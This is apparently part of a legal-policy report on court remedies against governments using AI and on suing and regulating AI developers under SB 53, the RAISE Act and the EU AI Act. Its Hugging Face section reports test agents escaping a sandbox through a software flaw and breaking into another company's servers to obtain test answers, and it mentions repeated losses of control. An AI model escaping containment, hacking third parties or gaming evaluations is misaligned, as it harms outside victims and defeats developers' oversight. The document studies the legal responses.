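The defence excuses the judges more than the governments. The justices could not have known in 1943 about a report that officials had tried to destroy, but the officials knew about it. In January 1942 a naval intelligence officer, Kenneth Ringle, had estimated that fewer than 3% of Japanese Americans might be dangerous, and that the most dangerous were already in custody or known to the authorities. He recommended dealing with people individually.

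The defence also weakens with time. A judge asked to lift the curfew in March 1942 had good reason to hesitate. By December 1944 Japan was in retreat and the army had had more than two years to hold individual hearings, but the Court still judged the exclusion by what commanders might reasonably have feared in 1942. A court could instead accept an urgent claim for a few months and then require evidence. The phone-records orders came close to this, since they expired about every 90 days, but only the government argued when they came up for renewal.

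## Remedies, and whether governments obey them

A judge who finds that a government has broken the law must still choose an order, which determines what happens to the software. In the hypothetical welfare case, a model stopped people's payments without the warning or the caseworker's decision that the statute required. A court can respond in five main ways, which it can combine.

| Remedy | What the court does | Effect on the agency's model | Main weakness |
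|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | States that stopping payments this way is unlawful | None, unless the agency acts on it | Officials who ignore it break no order |
| Vacatur | Cancels the rule or decision that let the model stop payments | The model loses its legal authority | The agency can try again with a new rule |
| Injunction | Orders officials to do something or stop doing it | Officials must switch the function off, at least for the claimant | Someone has to check that they did |
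| Repayment | Orders the agency to return the money | None | In the US, often needs a different court |
| Deletion | Orders the agency to destroy data, outputs or a model | The agency loses the tool or what it runs on | Copies are hard to find |

### What happens to a running system

A declaration works when the government is willing to follow it. In December 2025 Judge Sunshine Sykes declared that the Trump administration could not hold a large group of immigrants without a chance of bond. *Trump flouts lower court rulings in unprecedented display of executive power* (2026), an Associated Press investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, reports that a senior Justice Department official insisted her ruling was not binding and that the detentions continued. By February she was accusing officials of seeking "to erode any semblance of separation of powers".

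Vacatur is stronger, but US judges sometimes withhold it. They weigh the seriousness of the errors against the disruption that cancelling the decision would cause, and may leave it in force while the agency repairs it. The D.C. Circuit did this in August for Hesai, the Chinese company that had received no proper notice, so Hesai stayed on the list even though it won. The government asked for the same treatment in Anthropic's California case. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused because the errors went beyond procedure and the government had shown no harm from more than five months under a temporary block. Judge Rita Lin contrasted this with a case in which vacatur risked regional blackouts. An agency that had built its hospitals or air traffic control around an unlawful model could make a similar argument, and heavier reliance on the model would improve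 its chance of keeping it for a while.

Lin also granted an injunction, because vacatur would not have stopped agencies from carrying out the President's order. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) temporarily barred agencies from acting on that order or issuing any instruction to further it, and required them to certify their compliance by 6 April. It protected Anthropic from a punishment, but it did not require the department to use Claude or prevent it from moving to another supplier by lawful means.

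The company also cannot easily recover what it lost in the meantime. The D.C. Circuit accepted in April that Anthropic's financial losses would be irreparable if the company had no way to recover them from the government after winning.

Courts and regulators have more experience with deleting data than with deleting models. In 2019 Britain's data protection regulator ordered the tax authority, HMRC, to delete the voice recordings of about five million callers, which HMRC had been using without proper consent to identify them. In a 2021 settlement, the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo app Everalbum delete the facial recognition models it had built from users' pictures.

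Erasing a record from a training set does not remove what a model has already learned from it. To do that, the developer must retrain the model without the record or use an approximate "unlearning" method that outsiders can hardly verify. But governments usually buy frontier models rather than train them, then connect them to a database, perhaps after extra training on their own files. A judge should therefore first target the database, the model's past outputs and any specially trained copy. Destroying the general model would achieve little, since the agency could get the same one from the developer again.

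### People who did not sue

Until June 2025, if an agency's model stopped 10,000 people's payments and one of them sued, a US judge could order the agency to stop using the model on anyone.

In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that federal judges probably have no power to issue universal injunctions, which block a policy even for people who have not sued. The case arose from President Trump's order denying citizenship to some children born in the United States, which three trial judges had blocked nationwide. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that an injunction may be no broader than necessary to give each plaintiff complete relief. Opponents of universal injunctions had long complained that a challenger could lose in many courts and still halt a national policy by winning in one. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, objected that the government could now keep applying an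 unlawful policy to anyone who had not sued.

One of the three remaining routes to wider protection is complete relief for one person, which sometimes helps others. When a judge orders a noisy neighbour to turn the music down, the whole street can sleep. Similarly, if the agency could not exempt the claimant without switching the model off, everyone else would benefit too. Lin's injunction was also broad, covering many agencies, because the only claimant, Anthropic, was suffering harm from all of them.

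A claimant can also bring a class action on behalf of everyone in the same position. Thirteen days after *CASA*, a judge in New Hampshire blocked the citizenship order for a class of affected children. This route suits automated decisions because a class can include people who never learned that a model had handled their files. The judge must first agree that their claims have enough in common, which is easier to show if the model applied the same unlawful procedure to everyone than if it made a different mistake in each file.

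The third route is vacatur, which the Court expressly left undecided. If "set aside" in the Administrative Procedure Act means cancelling a rule for everybody, the other 9,999 recipients are protected too. But vacatur requires a rule or decision to cancel. If an agency quietly started using a model with no document authorising it, the judge might have only the individual stops to set aside.

### Twenty-seven days, and 181

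Anthropic got its first order quickly by the standards of litigation. The table counts days from 27 February 2026, when the President told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and includes three of the company's model announcements. The first announcement comes from Lin's ruling, the second from Anthropic's system card for the two models, and the third from a Reuters report, *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (2026).

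| Date in 2026 | Days since 27 February | In court | New models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | 27 | Temporary block in California | |
| 7 April | 39 | | Mythos |
| 8 April | 40 | D.C. Circuit refuses to suspend the other designation | |
| 9 June | 102 | | Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 |
| 27 August | 181 | Final ruling in California | |
| 22 September | 207 | | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 25 September | 210 | D.C. Circuit rules for the government | |

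Only the temporary block came before the supplier released its next model. The later rulings still mattered because the dispute was about the supplier, and a ban on a supplier also covers anything it releases later. A case about how one version chose its targets would have been out of date by August.

Anthropic lost business even in those 27 days, which were really 34 because Lin delayed the order for a week. Within hours of the President's post, the General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies, announced that it was suspending Anthropic's models. The Treasury had removed them by the end of the following week. One of Anthropic's partners, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers contacted the company, worried about the government's measures. Customers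 who have already switched have little reason to go through the trouble of switching back, even after a judge cancels the government's instruction.

The department had 180 days, starting on 5 March, to remove Claude, and Lin issued the final ruling on day 175.

### The designation that survived

The August ruling ended the ban across the civilian agencies and Secretary Pete Hegseth's wider ban on military contractors, but the exclusion under the second statute stayed in force.

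Contractors still have a duty to comply with the remaining exclusion, according to The National Law Review. Under standard clauses in many federal contracts, they may have to identify any direct or indirect use of Claude in government work, report it, and stop if the department tells them to. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says it is unclear whether the duty covers office tasks outside the contract work, such as a contractor's own administration. A cautious company will probably stop using Claude for any work connected to a defence contract, whatever the judge in California decided.

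Relying on two statutes is not necessarily improper, since Congress wrote both and each has its own conditions. But a claimant's win under one statute leaves the action under the other intact unless the same flaw affects both. Retaliation for free speech could have been such a flaw, because it would make a designation unlawful under any statute. Lin found retaliation, but the D.C. Circuit saw "no causal connection" between the company's speech and the exclusion. In opposing Anthropic's request for a rehearing, the government argued that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

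### Counting disobedience

The Anthropic dispute offers little evidence of outright defiance. Lin recorded that the government had been complying with her temporary order for more than five months. Outlook Business, relaying Bloomberg, reported after her final ruling that the Pentagon was still winding down its use of Claude and meant to finish by 30 September, according to a government lawyer. Her order had left the department free to change suppliers, and the second designation was still in force. When the D.C. Circuit upheld that designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael posted that "the hammer of justice has smashed" the company's arguments, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. His post at least suggests that he still expects the courts to settle the dispute.

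The wider record of compliance is worse. The Associated Press counted 31 lawsuits in the second Trump administration's first 15 months in which a federal trial judge ruled that the administration was violating an order. That is about one in eight of the lawsuits in which courts had at least temporarily blocked its actions. Reporters started from cases that watchdog groups had compiled, searched news reports for more, and checked them against court records. In one case, over school mental health grants, districts around the country sent layoff notices to staff after the Education Department sidestepped the order protecting the money.

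The government disputes most of these findings. According to WTOP News' *Takeaways from AP report on Trump administration’s defiance of lower court orders* (2026), a White House spokeswoman called the judges' rulings "unlawful", and Justice Department lawyers usually argued that the orders did not cover what officials had done. In 15 of the 31 lawsuits, a higher court then allowed the underlying policy, limited the trial judge's response to the violation, or both. Will Chamberlain of the Article III Project, a conservative legal group, takes this as proof that the trial judges were overreaching.

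The reversals matter, but they don't excuse earlier disobedience, because a party that thinks an order is wrong has to obey it until a court suspends or overturns it. Officials eventually backed down in about a third of the 31 cases.

The count misses violations that no judge ruled on, and it depends partly on what watchdogs and reporters noticed. The comparison with earlier presidents is even weaker because it relies on what legal scholars and former judges could recall, which was at most a few violations in a full term. *The "Presumption of Regularity" in Trump Administration Litigation (5th edition)* (Goodman, Watt and Morganstein-Foley, 2026) tracks conduct that has led judges to stop presuming that officials act properly, which covers much more than disobedience.

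The most informative figures come from New Jersey, because the Justice Department produced them itself. Judge Michael Farbiarz had demanded an account of its compliance in immigration cases. Davis Vanguard's *Federal Judges Confront DOJ’s Growing Noncompliance Amid Mass Deportation Push* (2026), which relays a Politico report, lists the violations across 547 cases since early December 2025:

- 17 transfers out of the state after a judge had forbidden them
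- 12 missed deadlines for bond hearings
- 10 failures to produce evidence
- 6 missed deadlines to respond to orders
- 3 missed deadlines to release people
- 3 releases on conditions that a judge had prohibited
- 1 deportation to Peru despite an injunction

The total is 52, or roughly one for every ten cases. The department called them unintentional, expressed regret and blamed the volume of work. Most of them do look like the mistakes of an overloaded office, but that may make no difference to the person in Peru. Farbiarz replied that if the deportation drive was causing the errors, he needed a plan to reach "100% compliance".

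Chief Judge Patrick Schiltz in Minnesota, a George W. Bush appointee, was less inclined to accept overload as an excuse. He listed nearly 100 orders that he said the immigration agency ICE had violated in about a month, as The UnPopulist's *ICE Is Systematically Defying Court Orders* (2026) recounts.

These counts are relevant to AI, although none of them concerns an AI system, because a mass deportation programme, like an automated agency, makes decisions faster than its lawyers can check them against court orders. If a judge exempts 300 people from a model's decisions, somebody has to enter all 300 names into the software and keep them there after the next update.

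### Contempt

A court's main tool against disobedience is contempt. In civil contempt, the judge fines or detains someone until they comply. In criminal contempt, the judge punishes past disobedience, which normally requires proof that it was deliberate.

Contempt of court has weak points as a remedy when the offender is the executive branch. The US Marshals, who carry out arrests for the courts, belong to the Justice Department. So do the prosecutors, although a judge can appoint a private lawyer if they decline a criminal contempt case. A president can also pardon criminal contempt, as Trump did in 2017 for Joe Arpaio, an Arizona sheriff who had defied an order to stop detaining people on suspicion of being in the country illegally. Higher courts are also wary of contempt. In April 2025 Judge James Boasberg found probable cause that officials had committed criminal contempt by sending deportees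 to a prison in El Salvador despite his order. An appeals panel threw out that finding in August.

In *The Endgame of Administrative Law* (2018), Nicholas Parrillo searched federal court records and found that judges had held agencies in contempt fairly often, but that higher courts almost never let a fine or imprisonment stand. He thought a contempt finding still worked, because officials and their lawyers are ashamed of it. The effect depends on officials caring about being found in contempt.

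British judges rely on governments to obey their orders too. In 1991 the Home Secretary, Kenneth Baker, cancelled a deported teacher's return from Zaire after a judge had ordered the government to bring him back. Two years later the House of Lords held that a minister could be in contempt of court, but ordered no punishment beyond legal costs.

Commentators disagree about whether American judges should use contempt more. *The Trump Justice Department Is Way Too Comfortable Violating Court Orders* (2026), published by Balls and Strikes, a legal site critical of the administration, argues that judges have the tools and need only use them. De La Hoz acknowledges in *Judges Have One Defense Against Trump They (Mostly) Haven’t Used Yet* (2026) that judges have had good reason to hold back. A sanction that an appeals court overturns, or that marshals decline to carry out, leaves the judge weaker.

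A modest threat against a named person may work better. In January 2026 Judge Schiltz ordered the acting head of ICE to appear in court and explain why he should not be held in contempt for the agency's failure to release a detainee. The agency released the man, and Schiltz cancelled the hearing.

### Why governments usually comply

President Truman gave the steel mills back on the day he lost in the Supreme Court, without anyone having to threaten him. The strike he had feared then went ahead and lasted more than seven weeks.

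Australia's government also gave way over Robodebt without a contempt case, though more slowly. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, its senior legal adviser in court, told it that averaged income alone could not prove a debt. The government conceded Deanna Amato's case that November. The court's order covered only her debt, but the same fault affected hundreds of thousands of other people, and a law firm had just started a class action for them. On 29 May 2020 the government announced that it would refund A$721 million to 373,000 people. In November 2020, on the day the class action was due to go to trial, it agreed to pay another A$112 million in compensation. It agreed to a further A$475 million in September 2025, after a public inquiry had uncovered new evidence of what officials knew.

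The declaration alone would probably not have produced those refunds. The government's own lawyer had told it that it would lose, and the class action meant that losing would cost it money. It also helped that the fault was simple arithmetic, so officials could identify the affected debts from their files. An agency that kept no record of which decisions its model had influenced might not know whom to repay, even if it wanted to.

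### A system in active military use

Judges are least willing to give orders during a war. The United States was fighting Iran when Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend its exclusion. In an order listed in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's record of the case, the judges called a suspension "a substantial judicial imposition on military operations" because it would make the military keep dealing with a supplier it did not want. They offered a fast hearing instead, heard argument 41 days later, and then took another 129 days to decide.

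In that case the department wanted to stop using a system. A judge could face the reverse, in which the armed forces want to keep using a model unlawfully. This could happen if Congress had required a named officer to approve every target a model proposes, and a claimant with standing proved that officers were skipping this step during a war.

The judge could leave the system running and promise a quick final ruling, as the D.C. Circuit did. This avoids a dangerous mistake, but the unlawful strikes continue for months. She could declare the practice unlawful and set a deadline for fixing it, much as Germany's Constitutional Court did with the police software in Hesse. Or she could order the whole system shut off immediately, which is hard to justify if troops depend on it for other things, such as spotting incoming missiles.

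A narrower order would deal only with the breach. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a trial judge had allowed the US Navy to train with sonar off California on six conditions meant to protect whales. The Navy contested only two of them, including a duty to shut the sonar down when a whale came within 2,200 yards. The Supreme Court struck out both because officers had sworn that these conditions would damage the training. When a judge sets separate conditions, the military at least has to explain which ones it cannot accept.

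Only the department could carry out such an order. Anthropic has no control over a deployed model, so the judge could not turn to the company if officers ignored her. She would need evidence from inside the department. The government version of Claude already records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic cannot see these scores, but the court could demand them under seal, along with the approval logs.

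When an officer's approval is missing, the narrow order seems best. The judge would require the approval from a fixed date, leave the rest of the system running, and have a senior official swear every month that the approvals took place. The Pentagon maintains that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions, so it would have trouble arguing that an order requiring one endangers troops.

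## Ruling on whether an AI developer has broken the law

A developer is not a public body, so a case about its conduct usually begins with a lawsuit or a fine rather than judicial review. For years these cases relied on general laws about privacy, copyright and honest trading. California, New York and the EU now also have laws specifically for AI developers, but courts have barely begun to interpret these new laws.

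### Duties in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Most of its duties apply to "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a frontier AI framework explaining how they will assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including those from models they use only internally. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from internal use.

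Under the California Legislature's *California Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026), a large developer owes up to $1 million per violation if it withholds a required document, makes a misleading statement that the Act prohibits, fails to report a serious incident or doesn't follow its own framework. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the money. Employees who suffer retaliation for reporting dangers can also sue, but can win only an injunction and their legal fees, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025).

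The duty to report incidents covers losing control of a model only if that causes death or bodily injury. A separate clause covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If a model escaped from a test and copied files from a stranger's server, the developer might therefore not have to report it.

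New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its first version would have allowed penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, an amendment cut these to $1 million and $3 million and adopted California's revenue threshold. As in California, the attorney general brings the case. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days unless the incident poses an immediate danger to life. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that a new state office can also add its own rules.

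### Judging a company by its own framework

SB 53 leaves each company to decide, in the framework it writes, how safe its models must be. The attorney general can then sue a company that does not follow its framework.

Suppose a company's framework promises that outside experts will spend two weeks trying to misuse every new model before employees use it. If the company allowed only three days, a judge could find the breach by checking the dates, but could not rule that the promised two weeks was too short. If the framework instead promised "appropriate testing", the judge would have to hear experts on what was appropriate, and the company's own wording would be the only standard to apply. The company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

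A dispute in February 2026 was over this kind of wording. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that the company's framework required. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work by itself for long periods. No court has ruled on the dispute. Only the attorney general can sue under SB 53, so the group could not ask for a ruling under that Act.

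An obvious objection to the law is that a careful company that makes detailed promises takes a greater legal risk than one that promises little. The defence is that nobody yet knows which tests work well enough to put in a statute, and that publishing a promise at least stops a company from quietly abandoning it. This seems a reasonable start, though it depends on developers continuing to write promises that a judge can check.

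The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) includes a finding that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. The finding does not create a legal duty, but a lawyer suing under another law could quote it.

### How the EU imposes a fine

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. Many developers have signed a code of practice under which they write their own safety frameworks, so developers' own promises matter in Europe too. But the Commission,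 the EU's executive, can also find that a framework falls short of the Act.

The Commission alone enforces these duties, through its AI Office, and has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. If it suspected a developer of releasing a model without properly testing its hacking ability, it would normally begin by requesting documents, and it could fine the developer for a misleading answer. If the documents did not settle the matter, the Commission could demand access to the model and evaluate it, or appoint independent experts to do so. It could then require the developer to reduce the risk or take the model off the market.

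Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and consider the reply. It must also find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to developers with a turnover above €500 million, so one with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

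The company can challenge the decision in the EU's General Court within about two months, and can then appeal on points of law to the Court of Justice. EU judges can usually only annul a Commission decision, but they may cancel, reduce or increase a fine under the AI Act. They have used the same power in competition cases. In September 2022 the General Court cut Google's fine over its Android phone software from €4.34 billion to €4.125 billion, more than four years after the Commission imposed it. A developer that appeals also runs a small risk of a higher fine. In a 2007 cartel case the judges slightly raised the fine on the chemicals company BASF.

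| | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts against the developer | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |
| Who first decides on a penalty | A court | A court | The Commission, subject to review by the EU courts |
| Maximum, turnover of 20 billion | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | €600 million |
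| Maximum, turnover of 300 million | None, because the company is below the threshold | None, for the same reason | €15 million |

Ignoring exchange rates, the larger company would have to commit 600 violations in California, or 201 in New York, to owe as much as one maximum EU fine. The total would depend largely on how a judge counted violations, and SB 53 does not specify whether a company that skips a promised safeguard for 90 days has violated the Act once or 90 times. Even if the judge counted 90 violations, the $90 million penalty would be 0.45% of $20 billion.

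### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had reduced their safeguards and put them in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be isolated. According to Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026), the sandbox's only link to the outside was through a piece of third-party software. On 9 July AI agents running on the models found a flaw in that software and reached the internet. Two days later they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to get the answers to the test. OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

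The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, punishes anyone who "intentionally" accesses a computer without authorisation. No employee told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The engineers who started the test intended the agents to attack practice targets, and software cannot be a defendant. In early August the Ninth Circuit ruled in another case that, under this statute, a person accesses the computer, not the AI tool. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) adds that the difficulty is identifying that person.

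Mondaq suggests that a company which disables safeguards while leaving an internet connection in place might fall under a clause about recklessness. But the recklessness in that clause concerns the damage, and somebody must still have accessed the computer intentionally. A prosecutor could argue that people who keep running hacking agents after earlier escapes have accepted what the agents will do, but that would stretch the meaning of "intentionally" considerably. Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted in The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, doubted that a criminal case would succeed.

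*AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that nobody had brought criminal charges by mid-October. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) to people who operate AI agents.

Hugging Face could have sued for damages, but its head, Clément Delangue, said on 31 July that it would not do so for now. A claim under the hacking statute would face the same problem with intent, and the statute also bars civil claims for negligent software design. A claimant would therefore have to rely on the ordinary law of negligence. Weil, in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?*, points out that an employer is liable for what employees do in the course of their work, even if it trained and supervised them well. A nightclub is liable if its bouncer is too rough at the door, but not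 if he leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. The agents resemble the rough bouncer because they were pursuing the goal OpenAI had given them. But the law doesn't treat software as an employee, so a claimant would have to prove that OpenAI's own staff were careless.

Weil thinks negligence could be hard to prove. Reducing the safeguards may not have been unreasonable, since such a test can show a developer what a model is capable of. Frontier model testing has no settled standard of care, and the developer holds most of the evidence. He proposes strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm even if it was careful, as the keeper of a wild animal does. Strict liability would place the cost of harm from testing on the developer, which chooses how much testing to do. But a company that had taken every known precaution would still have to pay, and might respond by testing less,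 which could leave dangerous abilities undiscovered until after release. Calo expects negligence to become easier to prove anyway, because no developer can now claim that such an escape was unforeseeable.

### California's lawsuit

California acted without waiting for Hugging Face. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company in San Francisco on 16 November.

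The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents were already escaping in the weeks before the attack. It also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and misled the public about how closely it monitored its tests. During the investigation, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing. It had made only 27 incidents public, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, which cautions that the higher figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. The incident that may hurt OpenAI most happened on 20 September, after the company had strengthened its security, when an agent left its sandbox during a training run. OpenAI noticed within minutes, but the run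 allegedly continued for two more hours.

The state makes two claims, and neither requires it to prove that anyone intended to hack Hugging Face. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices. A statement likely to mislead the public can break this law even if the company didn't intend to mislead anyone. The second is public nuisance, which covers conduct that unreasonably interferes with the rights of a large number of people. Bonta argues that the possible harm from unsafe testing outweighs its value to society.

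The nuisance claim is the less certain of the two. California's courts have interpreted nuisance broadly, and in 2019 paint companies that had promoted lead paint for homes agreed to pay $305 million to settle a nuisance case. Courts in other states have been more cautious. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million nuisance award against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, reasoning that nuisance law was not meant to regulate products. OpenAI can argue that breaking into one company's servers did not interfere with a right of the general public. The state will presumably answer that the next target could be a hospital or a power grid.

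Neither claim is brought under SB 53. Nobody died in the break-in, so it may not have been a reportable incident. The allegation about internal policies would fall under the duty to follow a published framework if the policies were in that framework. The state could still rely on SB 53 indirectly, because breaking another statute counts as an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

The state wants an injunction, any profits from the alleged misconduct and a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If the judge counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalties would be at most $400,000 in total. But in a 1973 case about door-to-door encyclopedia sales, the California Supreme Court held that a seller commits one violation for each person it misleads, so misleading one million Californians could cost each entity up to $2.5 billion. The maximum penalty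 is therefore far higher for the claim about OpenAI's statements than for the claim about the attacks, although a judge may set a much lower figure.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). His objection has some merit, since Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its own models had broken into three organisations during tests. But an attorney general doesn't have to sue every developer at once, and a company has no defence merely because its competitors did the same.

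OpenAI also says it published detailed reports on the incident, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the state. If every admission leads to a lawsuit, other developers may admit less. The state disputes that OpenAI cooperated, alleging in its complaint that the company answered the subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. A judge can now order OpenAI to produce its internal records, which may be the most useful result of the suit.

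Four non-profit groups brought a wider case the same month against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies neither fully understand nor can reliably control their models, and asks for an injunction. Private parties can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property. The groups may rely on a 2023 ruling that let a doctors' association sue the insurer Aetna because the association had spent staff time responding to Aetna's policy. Even if the groups can sue, a judge granting the injunction would have to write an order precise enough for engineers to follow. An order not to train models the companies cannot control, for example, would be hard to enforce unless the judge decided what counts as control.

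Elsewhere the incident fits the new laws poorly.

| Law | Who could use it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Federal hacking statute | Federal prosecutors, or Hugging Face | No person intended the access |
| Negligence | Hugging Face | No settled standard of care; it has chosen not to sue for now |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | Attorney general, or someone who lost money | Proving that statements misled the public, and counting violations |
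| Public nuisance | Attorney general | Showing harm to the public at large |
| SB 53 | Attorney general | Nobody was hurt, and the framework's wording decides the rest |
| RAISE Act | New York's attorney general | Not in force until January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Excludes testing before a model goes on the market |

The EU exclusion does not cover a model that is already on sale. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. The Commission would have to separate what each model did, and most of the activity came from the unreleased one.

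### Rulings on developers so far

Courts have judged developers mainly under older laws, with mixed results for the authorities. In December 2024 Italy's data protection authority announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI, partly for training ChatGPT on personal data without a proper legal basis. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed. A court in Rome annulled it in March 2026.

A British case shows how long such a review can take. In May 2022 the data protection regulator fined Clearview AI, an American company that had collected billions of faces from the internet, about £7.5 million. A tribunal overturned the fine in 2023, ruling that the regulator had no jurisdiction because Clearview sold its service only to foreign police and security bodies. In October 2025, more than three years after the fine, a higher tribunal decided that the regulator did have jurisdiction and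 sent the case back, with no ruling yet on whether Clearview deserved the fine.

Copyright owners have had more success against AI developers than regulators have. In June 2025 a federal judge in California held that Anthropic could lawfully train its models on books, but could not keep a library of more than seven million pirated copies. The company settled for $1.5 billion, 1,500 times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53. The authors had two advantages over the regulators. US copyright law provides statutory damages for each infringed work, and the authors could prove the copying without understanding how the model worked.

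Several states are also suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users. Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* describes Florida's lawsuit against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, as the first by a state. By mid-November at least eight states had sued, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The states accuse the company of hurting children and deceiving adults.

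### Challenges to the state laws

A developer can also challenge the law itself. In April 2026 xAI sued to stop a Colorado law that required developers to take reasonable care against discrimination by AI systems used in decisions such as hiring. The company argued that the law would violate the First Amendment by forcing it to retrain its Grok model to express the state's view of fairness. It also argued that Colorado was regulating business in other states, because the law applied to any system that affected even one Colorado resident.

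The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side two weeks later. According to the National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026), the department claimed that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it exempted systems that companies use to increase diversity. In December 2025, President Trump had issued an order setting up a task force to challenge state AI laws. Such an order cannot cancel a state law, so the department has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. Colorado's legislature replaced the law with a narrower one in May.

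The arguments against Colorado would not all work against SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Neither has an exemption for diversity, so the equal protection claim has little basis. The claim about regulating other states has been weaker since 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California rule on how pigs must be housed if their pork is sold in the state, even if they are raised elsewhere. The free speech claim is the more serious threat, because both Acts require companies to publish documents about risk. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined hate speech and misinformation, because it forced them to take positions on controversial subjects. A state would reply that a safety framework describes the company's own procedures, and that courts allow governments to require factual statements about a product.

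In an early test that favours the states, a federal judge refused xAI's request to block a different California law, which requires developers to disclose what is in their training data. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where California argues that the law serves "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

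Developers complain more broadly that fifty states could impose fifty sets of rules on one model. New York weakened this argument when it copied much of California's SB 53, but the two states still have different reporting deadlines, and New York's new office may add more differences. A draft bill by two House members, one from each party, would set a single federal standard. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that it would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and bar states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". The ban would probably cover SB 53 and the RAISE Act. California's claims under nuisance and unfair competition law might survive, because those laws apply to every business, but OpenAI would certainly argue that a lawsuit over how it tests its models targets their development.

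## Auditing AI developers

California sued OpenAI four months after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. An independent audit should catch such problems sooner, because an outside body examines the developer regularly, whether or not anyone has complained. Accountants do this every year for publicly traded companies. The practice is new and mostly voluntary for frontier AI.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires this (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Since 2023, New York City has required employers to have an independent bias audit for some hiring software, which the law firm DLA Piper (2026) overlooks when it calls the Illinois Act the only US AI law with a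 third-party audit requirement.

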